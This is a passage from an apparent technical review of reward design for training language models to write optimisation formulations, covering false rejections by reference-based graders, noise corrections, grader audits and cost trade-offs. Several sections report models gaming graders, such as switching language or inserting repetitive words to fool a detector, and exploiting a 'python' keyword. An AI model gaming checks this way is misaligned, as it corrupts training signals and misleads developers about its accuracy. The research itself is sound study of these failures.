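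A correct formulation could lose part of the reward because of symmetry breaking. For example, if it requires machine 1 to work longer than machine 2, it forbids a known feasible schedule with more hours on machine 2. The grader could avoid this by trying the same schedule with the machine labels swapped.

### Which comparisons are controlled

Jiang and colleagues made the clearest comparison of reward designs by retraining OPT-Zero with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The average score fell from 81.6% to 68.0%, and the score on MAMO ComplexLP fell from 58.6% to 24.3%. Partial credit helps when every answer in a group is wrong, because training can still favour answers whose code runs. The benefit may be smaller for other starting models. OPT-Zero starts from a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, while PEARL started from an instruction-tuned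 model and made large gains with no partial credit except for format.

SIRL's tests of the bonus and Partial KL also change one part of the training at a time. None of these experiments compares a value reward with a reward for matching a reference model.

The closest thing to a comparison with imitation is between OMSO and ORLM, which fine-tunes on reference programs. Guan and colleagues reproduced ORLM on the same starting model and evaluated both methods the same way. OMSO averaged 60.5% and ORLM 59.4%, a gap too small to settle which training signal is better. The amount of training data may also differ, because OMSO used 3,000 problems and the paper describes ORLM's training set as the full dataset.

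Guan and colleagues found a much larger difference when they switched from Gurobi to OR-Tools without further training. OMSO averaged 52.6%, the untrained model 38.5% and ORLM only 3.2%. They conclude that imitation makes a model dependent on the solver code in its examples. That is plausible, but a value reward doesn't reliably prevent the same problem. When Lu and colleagues evaluated the released SIRL model, it averaged 66.8% with Gurobi, the library it had trained on, and 36.8% with Pyomo.

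Guan and colleagues also had two graduate students assess answers to 516 problems. ORLM wrote correct constraint code in 78.7% of cases and OMSO in 59.7%, although OMSO was better on objectives (87.8% compared with 78.7%). One would expect this if a value reward often misses constraints that don't affect the optimum, while imitation teaches all of them. But another table in the paper lists 63.4% of the answers after reinforcement learning as fully correct, which is hard to reconcile with correct constraint code in only 59.7%. The students may have applied different standards in the two assessments.

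In PEARL, fine-tuning the starting model on reference solutions gave an average of 64.6%, reinforcement learning gave 70.4%, and doing one after the other gave 69.6%. These comparisons only partly isolate the effect of the reward, because the fine-tuned model learned to answer in one pass, while the reinforcement learning model learned to test and revise its code.

Lu and colleagues also retrained SIRL on PEARL's 13,800 problems, using the same starting model and solver library. PEARL averaged 67.9% and SIRL 57.2%, though they note that they didn't match computing time or tuning effort. Both systems reward matching the stored value, so this comparison is better evidence about the benefit of running and revising code than about the choice of reward.

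Comparisons between papers are even weaker. SIRL's developers report a score of 62.1% on MAMO ComplexLP, while Jiang and colleagues report 45.9% for the same model. Lu and colleagues report 79.3% with Gurobi and 2.7% with Pyomo. The papers use different benchmark versions and prompts, and these choices change SIRL's score by more than most reported differences between training methods.

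## Whether false rejections teach models to imitate reference answers

Critics of reference-based grading argue in four steps that it trains language models to copy:

1. The grader rejects some correct answers.
2. It rejects them because their form differs from the reference.
3. Training makes rejected answers less likely.
4. Over many problems, the language model can learn from the verdicts what the references look like.

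They conclude that training favours resemblance to the reference over correctness. The experiments with SIRL, OMSO, PEARL and OPT-Zero didn't test this conclusion, but theory and experiments from other fields are relevant to each step of the argument.

### Which correct answers lose the reward

The first step of the argument holds for some graders but not others. In Zhu and Xu's data, graph comparison rejected 22% of the answers whose feasible sets provably matched the reference's. Comparing optimal values rejected none of the 4,208 answers that the *OptArgus* experts judged fully correct. The argument therefore applies mainly to rewards for matching the reference's structure.

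For those rewards the second step is true by definition, but other false rejections don't depend on the answer's form. A slow formulation may hit the time limit, or the stored value may be wrong, in which case a correct answer fails even if its layout matches the reference exactly. A language model could learn a habit from wrong stored values only if many references contained the same mistake.

A checker's errors can also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a mathematics checker in which the errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and a correlation of 1 would mean the checker always erred on all eight answers or on none. Part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

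A model can learn less from false rejections when they cluster in the same groups. If the grader rejects all eight answers in a group, every advantage is zero, so training discourages none of them. The imitation argument applies only to groups in which the grader accepts one correct form and rejects another.

### One training step

Suppose a language model answers the paint problem in one of three ways. With probability 0.2 it writes a correct formulation that looks like the reference, with probability 0.6 it writes a correct one with a slack variable, and with probability 0.2 it gets the problem wrong. Each probability comes from a score that training can raise or lower. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the expected change in a score is proportional to

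p × (r − r̄),

where p is the probability of that kind of answer, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward over all answers.

A fair grader accepts both correct forms, so r̄ is 0.8 and the slack form's score changes by 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.12. If the grader rejects the slack form, r̄ falls to 0.2 and the change becomes 0.6 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.12. The table also includes two graders that reject correct answers at random:

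| Answer | Probability | Fair grader | Rejects the slack form | Rejects 30% of correct answers at random | Rejects 75% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, like the reference | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.028 | +0.01 |
| Correct, with a slack variable | 0.6 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.084 | +0.03 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.112 | −0.04 |

The grader that rejects the slack form gives each slack answer the same penalty as each wrong answer, but the model writes the slack form three times as often as the wrong answers, so its total penalty is three times as large.

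Randomly rejecting 30% of correct answers shrinks every number by 30% but leaves every sign unchanged. Randomly rejecting 75% also keeps the direction. The grader that rejects the slack form has the same false rejection rate as this second random grader, 75% of correct answers (0.6 out of 0.8), and both give an average reward of 0.2. A developer who knew only those two figures couldn't tell the graders apart.

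So the third step holds when rejection depends on form. The conclusion is still too strong, because this grader gives a wrong answer no reward, however closely it resembles the reference. If training continues in small steps, the share of wrong answers first rises very slightly, since the slack form loses a little more probability than the reference-like form gains. Once the reference-like form passes about 22%, wrong answers decline too, and the model ends up writing correct answers in one form.

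False rejections can make a model less accurate if the reference's form is harder to write. Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right in its own form and 50% in the reference's. If the grader rejects every answer in the model's own form, those answers earn no reward, while answers in the reference's form earn 0.5 on average. Training therefore moves the model towards the reference's form, and its accuracy falls towards 50% unless it also gets better at that form.

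### Theory for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when a noisy grader still teaches a model to answer correctly. Their result depends on

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

Correct answers become more common if J is positive, and wrong answers become more common if it is negative. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information. A grader that randomly rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.7.

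In their model, when training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the paint example, the noise reduces this difference from 1/0.4 = 2.5 to 0.7/0.496 ≈ 1.4, a drop of about 44%, compared with 30% without the division.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy, but real training runs end before the noisy runs can catch up. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with J = 0.3 finished at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without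 noise.

Other studies of random errors agree only in part. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still positive.

J doesn't capture how a grader that rejects answers by their form affects each form's score. Both graders in the table that reject 75% of correct answers have a J of 0.25, but one raises the slack form's score and the other lowers it.

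According to the theory, training with a fair grader can also make answers uniform, so uniform answers after training are weak evidence of false rejection. Under a fair grader, the slack form gains 0.12 and the reference-like form 0.04, because the slack form starts out more common. Rad and colleagues predict that this continues until the correct form with the highest initial probability has replaced the others. A language model that already wrote mostly like the reference before training would therefore end up writing that way almost all the time, even with a fair grader.

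### Corrections and appeals

If errors are random and their rates are known, training can compensate for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two corrections. The "backward" correction replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer is worth about 1.43 and a rejected one nothing. A correct answer passes 70% of the time, so it earns 1 on average, as it should. The "forward" correction needs only b and gives an accepted answer the weight b and a rejected one the weight b − 1.

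Both corrections assume that the grader is equally likely to reject any correct answer. With the grader that rejects the slack form, b is 0.75, so the backward correction raises the reward for an accepted answer to 4. The average reward for correct answers is again 1, but only the reference-like ones receive any. The pushes in the table grow fourfold, to +0.64 for the reference-like form and −0.48 for the slack form, so the correction makes the bias stronger. The forward correction leaves the pushes unchanged because it treats a rejected slack answer like any other rejected answer.

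An appeal to a second verifier can help with form, because it looks at the individual answer. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, a rule-based checker gave the first verdict and a small language model rechecked some of the answers it rejected. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Language model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
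|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone lowered the average for three of the four models. The second verifier can accept wrong answers, and the harm from this may have outweighed the benefit of rescuing correct ones. The method in the last column, which used the appeals to estimate the false rejection rate for the forward correction, improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

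Appeals must be frequent to protect a style, whether it is in the minority or the majority. Suppose the second verifier always recognises the slack form, but the grader appeals only 10% of rejections. The slack form's average reward is then 0.1, r̄ is 0.26, and the slack form's score still falls by 0.096. In this example, the score rises only if the grader appeals more than half of the rejections.

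### Training only on rejections

Some methods depend even more on the grader's rejections being right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) consider graders that detect errors reliably but can't confirm that an answer is correct. For instance, a program that fails a unit test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones.

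How strongly NOPO pushes the model away from a rejected answer depends on how the answer's probability has changed since training began. The push starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With NOPO's sharpness setting at 1, the push is about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original level. NOPO then multiplies the push by the share of accepted answers in the group, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect. Without this rule, training could push the model from one failure to another.

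Xu and colleagues measured how often rejected answers were wrong. The figure was 100% by construction for unit tests and logic-puzzle constraints, because a correct answer can't fail them. When a language model checked mathematics answers for errors, the figure was 95.8% or 97.4%, depending on the model.

In the paint example, only 25% of rejected answers are wrong, so three quarters of the push from NOPO would fall on correct answers with a slack variable. The push would get stronger as the reference-like form spread, with the multiplier rising from 0.19 if 3 of 16 answers pass to 0.5 if 8 pass. The shrinking push limits the damage to a form that is already rare, but nothing in the method restores that form.

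When rejections are reliable, NOPO could suit optimisation well because it doesn't favour some passing answers over others. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% on the first attempt after NOPO and 37.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With 512 attempts per problem, it solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that NOPO preserves more variety, though the experiments didn't count distinct correct solutions.

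A suitable grader for this method would test the returned plan against the constraints that the problem text imposes. Comparing coefficients would be unsuitable because a correct formulation can fail the comparison. Format checks are doubtful. Xu and colleagues count a required output format among the conditions that every correct answer meets, which is fair only if the prompt states the format.

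### What models learn to avoid

The best experimental evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. The models answered about 20% correctly at first and about 90% after training with a fault-free grader. The researchers then added false rejections that depended on the form of the answer.

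In one experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained the code for opening a displayed formula, which these models often used. The models first dropped the code, then learned the arithmetic, and finished about as accurate as under the fault-free grader. This supports the third step of the imitation argument and part of the fourth, since the models found the accepted form without seeing an example of it. It also counts against the argument's conclusion, because accuracy recovered.

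A harsher grader rejected every answer written in English. Its false rejection rate began near 100% and fell quickly as the models changed how they wrote. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. Both models' accuracy then improved, but after a longer delay than with the formula code.

These workarounds matter for the fourth step because the models learned whatever passed the check, which need not resemble a reference answer. Training with a grader makes answers more like the reference only if the forms it accepts are close to the reference, as they are with an isomorphism test. The rejection rate also falls as the model stops writing the forms that the grader rejects, so a grader can look fair by the end of training.

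Changing a formulation, however, may be harder than changing the notation of a sum. Suppose the reference for a routing problem uses the DFJ formulation and the model always writes MTZ. An isomorphism test then rejects every answer, so the model has nothing to learn from. Egashira and colleagues point out that rejecting every answer in a domain can produce only a plateau there. If the model writes DFJ in 1% of its answers, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one that uses DFJ, so learning can begin, but slowly.

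For false rejections to teach a model the references' style, that style also needs to be consistent. If half the references measure in litres and half in tens of litres, and the problem text doesn't indicate which to use, neither unit has an advantage across the whole training set. The rejections then act much like random noise, unless the model sees the same problems often enough to memorise which unit each one requires.

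A second experiment is closer to ordinary graders but harder to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the false rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the same answer always got the same verdict. Without corrections, average accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With the forward correction, it rose to 31.9%. But the grader also accepted 20% of wrong answers, so the fall can't be attributed to false rejections alone. A correction designed for random errors may still have worked because the grader accepted 55% of correct answers even in the disfavoured formats. An isomorphism test, by contrast, rejects every formulation with a slack variable that the reference lacks.

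Studies of naturally occurring rejections are weaker evidence about imitation, because they measure accuracy rather than style. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which correcting a mathematics checker's false rejections raised the average score after training from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, a model learned to append the box from which the checker reads the final answer. The model learned a convention, but this is weak evidence about whether a model would change its mathematics to pass the checker.

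### A parallel from software

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark tests whether a language model can fix 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects. Hidden tests, usually written for the original human fix, check the model's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

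At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, but these flaws alone affect about 16% of its 500 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct fix didn't need. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a fix that gave the function another name failed before the tests could check its behaviour. This is much like rejecting a correct optimisation formulation because its variables have the wrong names.

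OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problem descriptions or the original fixes, sometimes word for word, so all of them had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

The audit does link the two findings. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had extra information needed to pass the tests. In one example, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter, and inferred that the hidden tests would check for it.

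But this shows only that knowing the original solution helps a model pass strict tests, not that failing those tests taught any model to imitate it. GPT-5.2's reasoning also drew on release notes, which exist independently of the benchmark. Using the same tests as a training reward would probably reinforce answers with the remembered name over equally good ones without it, but the audit didn't test this.

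### The missing experiment in optimisation modelling

A direct test would train two copies of one language model on the same problems. One copy would be rewarded for matching the structure of the reference answer, and the other for passing a check that also accepts correct answers in other forms, such as those with slack variables or rescaled units. If the imitation argument is right, the first copy should write fewer correct answers in these other forms. A search for such an experiment in optimisation modelling found none, though one may exist.

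An existing model's resemblance to reference answers isn't enough to show that false rejections taught it to imitate them, because the resemblance has too many other possible causes. The model may have learned from textbooks that use the same style as the references, or from fine-tuning on reference programs. The prompt can also suggest a form, which is why Song and Cohen ask for a chessboard instead of their reference's variables.

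Some researchers want models' answers to resemble the reference. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) defines the quality of a formulation by its distance from "the one correct mathematical formulation", and aims to move answers structurally closer to it. The paint problem has more than one correct formulation. The paper assumes that this distance tends to increase with the error in the objective value. A slack-variable answer would still get full marks under a reward based on that error, but not under one based on structural distance.

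Song and Cohen note that repeatedly revising an optimisation model to satisfy unreliable checkers can move it away from what the problem means, so their system lets the language model dismiss a checker's feedback. A language model can't do this when a checker's result sets its training reward, because the update follows that result.

### Is imitation a bad thing?

A company with a hundred planning models will find them easier to maintain if they all name and arrange things in the same way, so a grader that teaches a common style might be useful. But the grader teaches the benchmark author's style, which may not be the company's. Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers in Chinese would likewise be inconvenient for a user who asked in English. If the prompt states which conventions to use, the language model can learn to follow them instead of always using the same ones.

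A reference may also solve faster, as the expert's dual formulation did compared with GPT-5.5's direct one. But a developer can reward speed without rewarding similarity to the reference. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds an efficiency reward only when the answer has earned full marks for its outcome. An unusual formulation that solves faster than the reference can then earn more than a copy of it.

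Many training rewards already accept most reformulations, and this objection narrows the argument more than any other. *OptiMind* (2025), like SIRL, OMSO, PEARL and OPT-Zero, bases its reward on a stored objective value that is not shown to the language model. Under such rewards, the table's fair column applies to the slack-variable answer.

Rewards based on the objective value can still teach a language model narrower conventions, such as the unit in which to store the total or the solver library the grader uses, but the model can usually adopt these without changing the constraints it writes. If developers fine-tune the model on reference programs before reinforcement learning, any imitation is more likely to come from that earlier stage.

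## Measuring a grader's false rejections and choosing how strict to be

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the grader accepts, which may not match the share that are correct. The two can differ enough that a weaker language model ranks above a stronger one.

### From error rates to scores

Let θ be a language model's true accuracy, b the grader's false rejection rate and a its false acceptance rate. A share θ of the answers is correct, and the grader accepts 1 − b of those. The other 1 − θ are wrong, and it accepts a of those. The observed score is therefore

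θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

Suppose the grader accepts no wrong answers. Model A solves 80% of the problems but likes slack variables, and the grader rejects 30% of its correct answers. Model B solves 70% and writes more like the reference, so it loses only 5%:

- A scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%.
- B scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%.

B scores 10.5 points higher than A, although A solves more problems. A would score higher only if the grader rejected less than about 17% of A's correct answers.

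False acceptances raise the score, whereas false rejections lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study graders that are themselves language models, but their formulas apply to any grader that answers yes or no. If a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the score is too high when true accuracy is below a/(a + b) and too low when it is above. With a = 30% and b = 10%, the crossover is at 75%.

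If both rates are known, solving the formula for θ corrects the score:

θ = (score − a) / (1 − a − b).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

Each language model's score should be corrected with that model's own error rates. If a benchmark's author corrects both scores above with the average false rejection rate, 17.5%, A gets 67.9% and B gets 80.6%, so the erroneous gap grows to 12.7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real data, where a language model graded two others' answers to biology questions. The quantity 1 − a − b was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same rates could put the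 wrong model ahead with high confidence.

### Auditing the grader

An audit measures the two rates on answers whose correctness the auditor already knows. Xin created such answers by applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 mathematics answers, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Rejecting a rewrite that preserves the meaning by construction is an error, with no need for an expert to judge it, and so is accepting one that changes the meaning. Zhai and colleagues did much the same for optimisation by adding slack variables to some formulations and deleting constraints from others.

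The paint problem is small enough to audit by hand. The reference has the solution (8, 16) and the value 80, and the question asks for a mixing plan that the workshop can compute again next month. Four variants are correct and two are not:

| Variant, with the plan its solver returns | Correct? | Stored vector | Stored value | Solution checked in the reference | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
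| Constraints in another order, (24, 8) | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Slack variable for machine time, (8, 16) | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Objective in cents, (8, 16) | yes | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Units of ten litres, (0.8, 1.6) | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| No machine-time limit, (40, 0) | no | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
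| No sales limit, (24, 8) | no | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| **False rejections** | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **False acceptances** | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The table assumes that the vector comparison reads only the two amounts of paint, and that the solution check can convert tens of litres.

The rows are more useful than the totals because they show what to fix. For example, the stored-value grader needs a rule about units, and the structural grader needs a way to handle extra variables.

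An audit's test cases can also be mislabelled. A cutting plane that is harmless when the workshop sells only full tins can exclude good plans when it sells fractions, so an auditor who adds it to the wrong formulation will count a correct rejection as a grader error. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a check for mislabelling in which two annotators judged 200 cases without seeing the expected results. They agreed on 96% of the cases before settling their differences, and their final judgments contradicted 2% of the audit's labels. The verifier wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid cases and wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid ones, so label errors were as common as the verifier errors the audit was meant to measure.

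Two rejections in 100 is also an imprecise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that still works when the count is small, runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

### From the audit to real answers

The structural grader rejected three of the four correct variants, but this doesn't mean that it rejects 75% of the correct answers in a benchmark. Language models don't write the variants equally often, as Xin says of mathematics answers. Suppose 1,000 correct answers to the paint problem break down like this:

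| Form of the answer | Answers | Structural match |
|---|---|---|
| Like the reference | 900 | accepts |
| Constraints in another order | 50 | accepts |
| Slack variable | 30 | rejects |
| Objective in cents | 15 | rejects |
| Units of ten litres | 5 | rejects |

The grader's false rejection rate on these answers is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The rate would be above 50% for a language model that writes slack variables half the time.

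The false acceptance rate depends on the mix of mistakes in the same way. When Liu and colleagues tested their solution check on errors made by language models, it caught 95% of the errors in variables, 79% of those in constraints and 72% of those in parameters. The false rejection rate also depends on how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. An audit on textbook examples could miss nearly all of these false rejections.

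To find the rate on real answers, experts have to review some. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. Experts look at a random sample from each group, without seeing the verdicts, and find that 20% of the rejected answers are correct and 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. The estimates are then:

- 0.20 × 400 = 80 correct answers rejected
- 0.95 × 600 = 570 correct answers accepted
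- a false rejection rate of 80 / (80 + 570), or about 12%.

The true accuracy is about 65%, compared with the grader's score of 60%. Reviewing only the rejected answers takes less work and still shows which correct answers the grader rejects, but it gives the false rejection rate only if false acceptances are negligible.

The number of rejected answers to review depends on the margin of error. For a margin m at 95% confidence, when a share q of them is correct, the sample size is

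n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m².

With q = 20% and m = 5 points, n is 246. That formula assumes a very large supply of rejected answers. There are only 400 here, so a sample of 246 / (1 + 245/400), or about 153, is enough. If nobody can guess q in advance, 50% is the safe choice, and the two sample sizes rise to 385 and 197. A margin of 5 points on the 20% means that between 60 and 100 of the 400 answers were wrongly rejected. This puts the false rejection rate between about 9.5% and 15%, before counting the uncertainty about the accepted answers.

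Correcting the benchmark score can take hundreds of expert-labelled answers. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 produce an interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same grader and a true accuracy of 50%, their variance formula implies that an interval 10 points wide needs about 640 labels, even if the benchmark is very large.

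### A layered grader

The graders in the audit make different mistakes, so combining them can help. A layered grader runs the cheap checks first and lets them accept an answer but never reject one:

1. Compare the structure of the answer with that of the reference. Accept a match and pass everything else on.
2. Try to prove that the two formulations are equivalent. Accept if the proof succeeds and pass the rest on.
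3. Run the remaining programs on several sets of data and test each plan in the reference model. Accept a program if all its plans are feasible and optimal. Reject it if a plan breaks a rule in the problem text or falls short of the optimum.
4. Abstain if there is no readable plan or the solver's status settles nothing, and send the answer to a person.

Only the third layer rejects anything, and only when it produces a bad plan. A slack variable or a symmetry-breaking constraint can't cause a rejection by itself.

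Suppose the first layer accepts 550 of 1,000 answers, the second accepts another 150, and the third settles all but 40 of the rest. Attempting proofs for the 450 answers the first layer didn't accept takes under an hour at 7 seconds each, SOVER's average. Reviewing the final 40 by hand takes less than 7 hours at 10 minutes each, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 167 hours. Until someone reviews the 40, evaluators can report the benchmark score as a range 4 percentage points wide.

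The same design is fast enough to use in training. Gupta and Joshi describe two mathematics systems in which a language model can review and overturn rejections. One added 6% to the time for each training step, and the other added 25.7% to the training time.

A layer that can accept an answer by itself has to be reliable, because its false acceptances stay in the final result. In the paint audit, accepting an answer if either the vector or the structure matches leaves one false rejection, the answer in tens of litres, and no false acceptances. Also accepting answers that match the stored value removes that false rejection but lets both broken formulations pass. In the *OptArgus* data, 27.8% of wrong answers returned the stored value, so any grader that accepts on a value match would accept at least that share of them, however good its other checks are.

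In general, if three checks each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, a grader that needs only one of them to pass accepts

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of wrong answers. If the checks never err on the same answer, the figure is 15%. False rejections move the other way. If each check rejects 10% of correct answers independently, all three reject the same one only 0.1% of the time. A grader that requires every check to pass has the opposite problem and rejects about 27% of correct answers. Real checks often fail on the same answers, which makes all these changes smaller.

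### Choosing how strict to be

How much each kind of error matters depends on what happens after the verdict. In a made-up example, a strict grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, while a lenient grader rejects 2% and accepts 15%.

**Ranking language models.** If a grader has the same error rates for every language model, it shrinks the gaps between their scores but doesn't change their order. A true gap of 10 points becomes 7.9 points with the strict grader and 8.3 with the lenient one. If the error rates differ between models, the order can change. Suppose the strict grader rejects 30% of A's correct answers and 5% of B's, as in the first example, and a company therefore chooses B. If the company has 10,000 problems a year and each failure costs 5 euros to fix, B's 1,000 additional failures cost it 5,000 euros a year.

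Expert review of 100 rejected answers from each model, at 10 euros an answer, would cost 2,000 euros and put A ahead by 10 points, give or take about 5, on that benchmark. The lenient grader ranks the models correctly without any review, giving A 81.4% and B 73.1%. It would get the order wrong only if it accepted more than about 43% of B's wrong answers while still accepting 15% of A's. That could happen, since value matching ranked SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B first among the thirteen models in *OptArgus* and the experts ranked it seventh.

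**Training.** Gupta and Joshi report that some researchers recommend high precision for training, meaning that nearly all accepted answers are correct, while others recommend a high value of 1 − a − b. These two measures can favour different graders. If the language model solves 20% of the problems, 95% of the answers that the strict grader accepts are correct, compared with 62% for the lenient one. But 1 − a − b is 0.79 for the strict grader and 0.83 for the lenient one.

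If errors are random, the simplest kind of training progresses at a rate proportional to that second number. A run that takes 1,000 steps with a perfect grader would take about 1,266 with the strict grader and 1,205 with the lenient one. The lenient grader saves about 5% of the steps, but a chance of more than about 5% that the whole run has to be repeated would cancel that saving.

Such failures do happen when a language model learns how to trigger a false acceptance. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In a programming study, weak tests raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, so training can't always exploit a false acceptance. It probably can when the grader accepts code that omits a constraint, because a model can easily leave one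 out on purpose. That favours the strict grader, provided its rejections don't depend on the form of the answer. If they do, training can push the model away from correct forms, and the step counts above no longer apply.

**Approving a plan for deployment.** Suppose a company checks 100 plans, of which 80 are correct. A person reviews every rejected plan for 50 euros, and each wrong plan that gets through costs 2,000 euros:

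| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to review | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 0.2 | 3 |
| Cost of reviews | 1,790 euros | 930 euros |
| Cost of wrong plans | 400 euros | 6,000 euros |
| Total | 2,190 euros | 6,930 euros |

The strict grader is much cheaper. If a wrong plan cost only 200 euros, the strict grader would cost 1,830 euros in total and the lenient one 1,530. The two totals would be equal if a wrong plan cost about 307 euros.

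A company usually has no reference model, so its choice may be closer to one between the two versions of Li and Hai's test battery. The strict version runs every test, while the other skips tests when a number's label doesn't match its use in the code. At the rates from their NL4OPT trial, with 80 correct formulations and 20 wrong ones, the strict version would require about 18 more reviews and catch about 2.3 more errors, or roughly eight reviews per extra error. It is worth using if missing an error is worse than doing eight more reviews.

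But even the strict version would miss 14 or 15 of the 20 wrong formulations. At 2,000 euros each, these misses would cost about 29,000 euros, while having a person review all 100 would cost 5,000 euros.
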